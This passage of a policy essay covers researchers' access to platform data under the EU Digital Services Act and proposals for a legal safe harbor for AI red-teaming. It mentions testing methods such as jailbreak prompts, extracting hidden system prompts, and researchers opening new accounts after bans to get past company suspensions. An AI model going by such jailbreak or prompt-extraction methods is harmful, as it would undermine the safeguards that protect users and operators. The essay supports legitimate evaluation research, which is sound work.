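X told the Commission that even public data can be sensitive, and that dishonest applicants might pass it to businesses or hostile governments. It cited Clearview, which scraped people's photographs from social media without their permission for commercial use.

Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X was already selling equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so it can hardly be too sensitive for researchers who have to meet security conditions. This is a strong answer to X but a weaker one to X's users, who may object to both the sale and the researchers' access. The law's conditions protect users more than a sale does, but only if someone checks that researchers meet them, and a researcher who scrapes without asking may never have been checked.

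Deleted posts raise the hardest question. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and erase whatever is no longer available. This protects a teenager who regrets a video, but it also destroys evidence if a propaganda network deletes its posts after an election. One compromise would be to let researchers keep deleted posts in a secure system, without names, and publish only totals. But some studies need names, such as those that trace which accounts worked together, and the Act leaves open what safeguards should apply to such studies.

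### The charge of censorship

On January 28, 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published a partly blacked-out copy of the decision, which the Commission had not yet released. They called the case "weak and a pretext for censorship", according to Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe’s €120 Million X Decision*. A 160-page report followed in February, accusing the EU of forcing companies to censor "what Americans say even in the United States", as quoted in Agence Europe's *United States slams European Digital Services Act*.

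The decision covers researchers' access to data, X's paid blue checkmarks, and its faulty public archive of advertisements. The Commission found the checkmarks misleading because X sold them without properly verifying who was behind an account. The decision does not order X to remove or demote any opinion. Marsh and Seiling add that the committee described the data as internal to X, although the dispute was about posts anyone can read.

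The Commission also issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok under the same article, and it observed that YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and others already gave qualifying researchers free access. Both points count against the claim, implied by the word "pretext", that the Commission singled out X for political reasons.

Critics have a better case against other parts of the Act. Companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include disinformation, and research using data obtained under Article 40 may be used to press them to remove lawful posts. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that a separate Commission investigation into how X handles illegal content and manipulated information was still open in January. But the same data can show that a platform removes too much, and without it neither side could check the other's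 claims about what platforms suppress.

### Does Article 40 cover chatbots?

Article 40 covers a chatbot only if it is part of a service that the Commission has designated as a very large platform or search engine. Grok's public replies on X are posts on such a platform, so a qualifying researcher could request or scrape them, including pictures like the ones Grok posted of real people in early 2026. A chatbot with its own website or app is covered only if the Commission designates it, which requires it both to have many users and to count as an online platform or search engine under the Act. A chatbot that searches the web is more likely to count as a search engine.

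Even then, Article 40(12) might not help much, because it covers publicly accessible data and most conversations with a chatbot are private. Researchers could ask for a company's internal records under Article 40(4), but neither provision clearly entitles them to send a chatbot thousands of test questions or to try to make it misbehave. For that, they still depend largely on the company's terms.

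## The proposed safe harbor for researchers who test AI models

Chatbot companies can shut out auditors more easily than social media companies can. Most chatbots require an account and reply in private, so a company can end an audit by closing the account. Its terms also tend to forbid requests that auditors need to make, such as asking a chatbot to write hate speech to find out whether it will.

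In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to punish people who run such tests in good faith and follow set rules. Lawyers call this kind of promise a safe harbor. An open letter supporting the idea soon had more than 300 signatures from researchers, artists, journalists and lawyers, according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*.

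### Two promises, and the duties that go with them

Under the legal promise, the company would not sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), make no claim under Section 1201, the copyright rule on technical locks, and waive any of its terms that forbid the tests. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

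The technical promise covers researchers' accounts, because a company that never sues can still stop a project by banning the person running it. Companies would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize these accounts, which gives them more leeway than the flat promise not to sue. They would restore any accounts they had penalized by mistake and offer a way to appeal. They would also offer a research program with independent review of applications, and agree not to limit research because its results might hurt them.

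Both promises cover any behavior that the company's rules forbid, including biased or abusive output. In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company has opened to testing;
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal;
- avoid violating privacy, disrupting the service, destroying data or making the product worse for other users;
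- stop if they come across other people's data, report it immediately and delete their copies.

Companies would still need to distinguish researchers from people who only claim to be. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

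The proposed alternative relies on registration and appeals. A researcher registers the project in advance, giving an affiliation, the sensitive topics and a timetable. If the company's software later flags the account, staff check whether the tests match the registration. A researcher who is suspended anyway can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

### Bans and the fear of bans

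Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had suspended the most. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

The paper describes one case openly. Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors, found that Midjourney would produce close copies of copyrighted pictures. Midjourney banned his account, then banned two more that he opened to finish the project, without refunding the subscriptions. At the time, its terms included a warning to anyone whose copyright infringement cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

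The rest of the evidence comes from informal conversations with colleagues. Some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting. Some chose milder tests, such as text instead of images, or shared their findings only with friends. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these conversations left out anyone too worried to begin, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But the people they spoke to belonged to their own professional circle and may have had more complaints than most.

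They also compared the policies of seven companies. The table shows how things stood in early 2024.

| Company | Protection for researchers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave reasons for blocking a user | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
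| Google | Unclear | No | In part | No |
| Cohere | Allowed stress tests, without a legal promise | No | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | In part | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

It is unclear whether Google had a safe harbor, because the paper credits it with one in the text but not in the table. OpenAI added "academic model safety research" to its protections after reading a draft of the proposal. Meta and Anthropic protected security research, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a Knight First Amendment Institute post by some of the same researchers, points out that both companies reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone was acting in good faith. A researcher could therefore follow every rule and still not know whether the protection applied.

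### Rules borrowed from computer security

The proposal copies arrangements that software companies already use for people who find security flaws. A vulnerability disclosure policy lists what outsiders may test, how to report a flaw and how long to keep quiet about it. The delay gives the company time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. Many companies also offer bug bounties, which were the model for Twitter's contest on photo cropping.

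In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must be testing, investigating or fixing a security flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the results mainly to improve security or safety. The policy guides prosecutors and does not stop a company from suing.

Biased answers and harmful advice fit this model poorly, partly because many existing protections cover only security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that testing an AI model for discrimination, inaccuracy or toxicity is not necessarily a "security" or "safety" activity.

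Proving a small racial bias can also take thousands of paired messages, whereas one successful break-in proves that a security hole exists. Anthropic's disclosure policy expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" a vulnerability, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Thousands of messages may well be the minimum for proving bias, but the company's software could flag them as an attack.

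Keeping a security hole secret protects users as long as attackers haven't found it. But a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice can harm people who ask it an ordinary question, and secrecy leaves them without a warning. The company also may not be able to fix the fault within 90 days, particularly if the fix requires retraining the model or if people disagree about what a good answer would be.

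### The Copyright Office's answer

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers study bias in generative AI. Other supporters wanted to widen it to "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover faults such as sexual images and copyright infringement. These supporters included a group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security testing.

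Opponents called the request far too broad. The organizations behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs worried that it would apply to disc players with built-in AI. But the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office to stress the value of the research.

The Office refused the exemption in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. Its reasons, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), were mostly good news for researchers. The Office agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But it concluded that Section 1201 was not what stood in researchers' way, because the methods they described did not break any technical lock:

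- Someone who opens a new account after a ban is using a valid login.
- Someone who runs into a limit on requests can slow down and try again later.
- A jailbreak prompt, meaning a message worded to get a forbidden answer, goes through the system like any other message.

The Office also found little evidence that fear of Section 1201 had stopped any research. In one study that supporters cited, researchers had cut back their tests of the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, because the company suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. The Office said that the suspensions, not the law, had limited the study. It added that Southen had finished the Midjourney project despite the bans. It also worried that an exemption would imply that similar tests outside it were illegal, when they probably were not.

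The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed on one point, as it thought tricking a model into revealing its hidden system prompt could count as bypassing a digital lock. It also asked the Office to interpret the existing exemption for security research as covering at least some research on biased output, but the Office declined.

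In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, written for the security company HackerOne, Cohen says the ruling reduced researchers' legal risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy agrees that a researcher threatened under Section 1201 for using one of these methods would now have a good reply. But it cautions that breaking encryption to study a non-security fault is probably still illegal, and that the ruling doesn't prevent claims under other laws, such as the CFAA.

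The ruling also has no effect on contracts. A lawyer for some of the opponents told the Office that it "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations". This strengthens the case for a safe harbor, because companies could remove the main obstacle themselves.

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of exemptions. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the petitions, which were due in August 2026, into ten classes. Supporters must submit evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027. The Office intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research should continue until 2030.

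### Flaw reports and HackerOne's framework

In 2025 researchers called for a better system for reporting flaws in AI models. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, trace the proposal to a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton. HackerOne argued there that companies' methods for managing security reports could also work for AI flaws.

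The same message may cause failures in several companies' models, which is less common with ordinary software. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, a problem that a standard report could solve. The report would need the exact messages and the number of tests, not just a single bad answer. The evaluators in the shopping chatbot study asked for these details.

In January 2026 HackerOne, whose platform companies use to receive reports from researchers, published a safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action over it, grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms, and support researchers if others sue them over authorized work (HackerOne, 2026). They can display a banner showing that they have adopted it.

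This is close to the legal promise that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but HackerOne's announcement didn't mention account bans or appeals. It also didn't name any company that had adopted the framework. It listed Anthropic and Uber among HackerOne's customers, but customers have to choose to adopt the framework.

The protection applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Many chatbots run on another company's model. The chatbot in the shopping study, for example, ran on Google's Gemini. If a store adopted the framework for that chatbot, the store's promise would not stop Google from enforcing its own terms.

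The largest AI companies also have their own arrangements for outside testers. OpenAI welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" on a page about security and privacy. CyberScoop reports that the company also takes applications from outside testers, selects among them, and commissions their work, which may take some of them as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI gains useful expertise this way, but it also chooses its auditors and what they test.

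Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose a vulnerability to anyone else until the company notifies them. It states in its policy that it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. This is reasonable for security holes, but the policy defines good-faith research as testing for a reportable vulnerability, which may not include a biased answer.

### What lawmakers have done

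In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who had co-written the proposal, took it to American policymakers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), they pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research and offer bug bounties but had not done the same for AI safety research. The Copyright Office also suggested that Congress "may wish to act".

A law could protect researchers from prosecution and cover companies that refuse to take part, which a company's promise can't do. Rules that only require testing help outsiders less. The EU's AI Act, for example, makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models describe their "internal and/or external adversarial testing", but a developer can meet that requirement with tests by its own staff. Researchers' right to public data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is stronger, but it seldom helps with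 chatbots.

### Misuse and good faith

The most obvious objection is that people will misuse a model and then call it research. Longpre and colleagues answer that a person's conduct would be judged afterward, and anyone who broke the law or ignored the rules would not be protected. This is a convincing defense of the legal promise, because someone who uses a chatbot for fraud has more to fear from prosecutors than from a lawsuit for violating its terms of service.

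The technical promise is riskier, since an account that stays open can keep producing harmful material. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts, of which 50 belong to researchers, and 5 percent of the other users falsely claim to be researchers. The company would receive about 500 false claims and 50 true ones. Even if it rejected 95 percent of the false claims and accepted all the true ones, about 25 impostors would get through, making up a third of the accounts it excused.

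Registration would make false claims harder, but the protection it offers would be limited. Under the proposal, a company could suspend any unregistered account. It could also suspend a registered one if it still had concerns, as long as it explained them to the researcher's institution.

Companies also have a conflict of interest when they judge whether a researcher acted in good faith, because the research may embarrass them. Longpre and colleagues therefore consider the most important condition of the legal promise to be that the company must not have sole discretion over that judgment. If the company sued, a court would decide the question. A banned researcher would rely on an appeal, for which an independent reviewer would be ideal but not required under the proposal.

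HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, its policy for security research, excludes extortion and uses "common security research best practices" to settle disagreements about good faith. AI research has fewer settled practices. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about basic matters such as whether to warn a company before publishing.

### Dangerous findings and other people's rights

A 90-day wait works best if the company can fix the flaw by then. Suppose a researcher finds a message that makes several models explain how to build a weapon. One company may block it within a week while the others do nothing, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Publishing the message after 90 days could still be dangerous. The researcher could publish how often each model failed and give the exact wording only to people who need it, though this would make the result harder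 to check.

A company can waive only its own rights. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, a photographer from suing over a copied picture, or a person from objecting to a fake nude. Longpre and colleagues warn that in some places it is a crime to knowingly generate certain images, even as a test. A researcher who wanted to know whether an image generator would sexualize children could face prosecution whatever the company promised. Longpre and colleagues ask governments for clear guidelines and, where appropriate, legal protection for responsible tests.

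Research also costs companies money, because every test uses their computers. The Copyright Office said it would have to consider this before allowing tests on servers that researchers had no right to use, since heavy use could make it harder to offer free or cheap services. A safe harbor could limit the number of requests, but the limit would have to be high enough for researchers to detect uncommon faults.

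### Does a voluntary promise bind anyone?

A published promise not to sue would probably have some legal force. A company that told researchers their tests were authorized would struggle to persuade a court that those tests were hacking, and American courts sometimes enforce a promise that someone has reasonably relied on. But the company could withdraw the promise for future tests. A promise to make "reasonable efforts" to keep accounts open would be harder to enforce.

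The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) supports voluntary promises partly because companies could learn how to act on reports by receiving them. OpenAI's response to the draft shows that persuasion can work. But companies that expect the most criticism have the least reason to volunteer, and the proposal doesn't penalize those that stay out.

### Ordinary users and automated testers

The legal promise would protect "anyone conducting good faith research", which could include a user with no training. The plan for reviewing flagged accounts is narrower, because one of its tests is whether the account belongs to someone at a recognized academic or research institution. The paper lists no institution for Southen, the artist whose bans it presents as evidence, so Southen might have failed that test.

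The duty of confidentiality is also a poor fit for everyday auditing. People found the bias in Twitter's photo cropping by posting examples and inviting others to try their own. If they had reported the first example privately and waited 90 days, few others would have joined in. Someone who gets an alarming answer from a chatbot may post a screenshot without knowing that the company has a disclosure policy. A rule that delayed publication of only the details useful to an attacker would leave users free to warn each other about bias or bad advice.

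Neither Longpre and colleagues nor HackerOne's announcement addresses AI agents that run tests on their own. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping agent as a tool, and by the same reasoning a safe harbor would protect the person or organization running the agent. That operator would also be responsible for the agent's mistakes. If an agent sends hundreds of messages overnight with nobody watching, its operator will find it hard to meet the duties to stay within the permitted systems and to stop on finding private data.

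An automated audit may also need safe harbors from two companies, because a promise from the company being tested would not stop the provider of the auditing model from closing the researcher's account.
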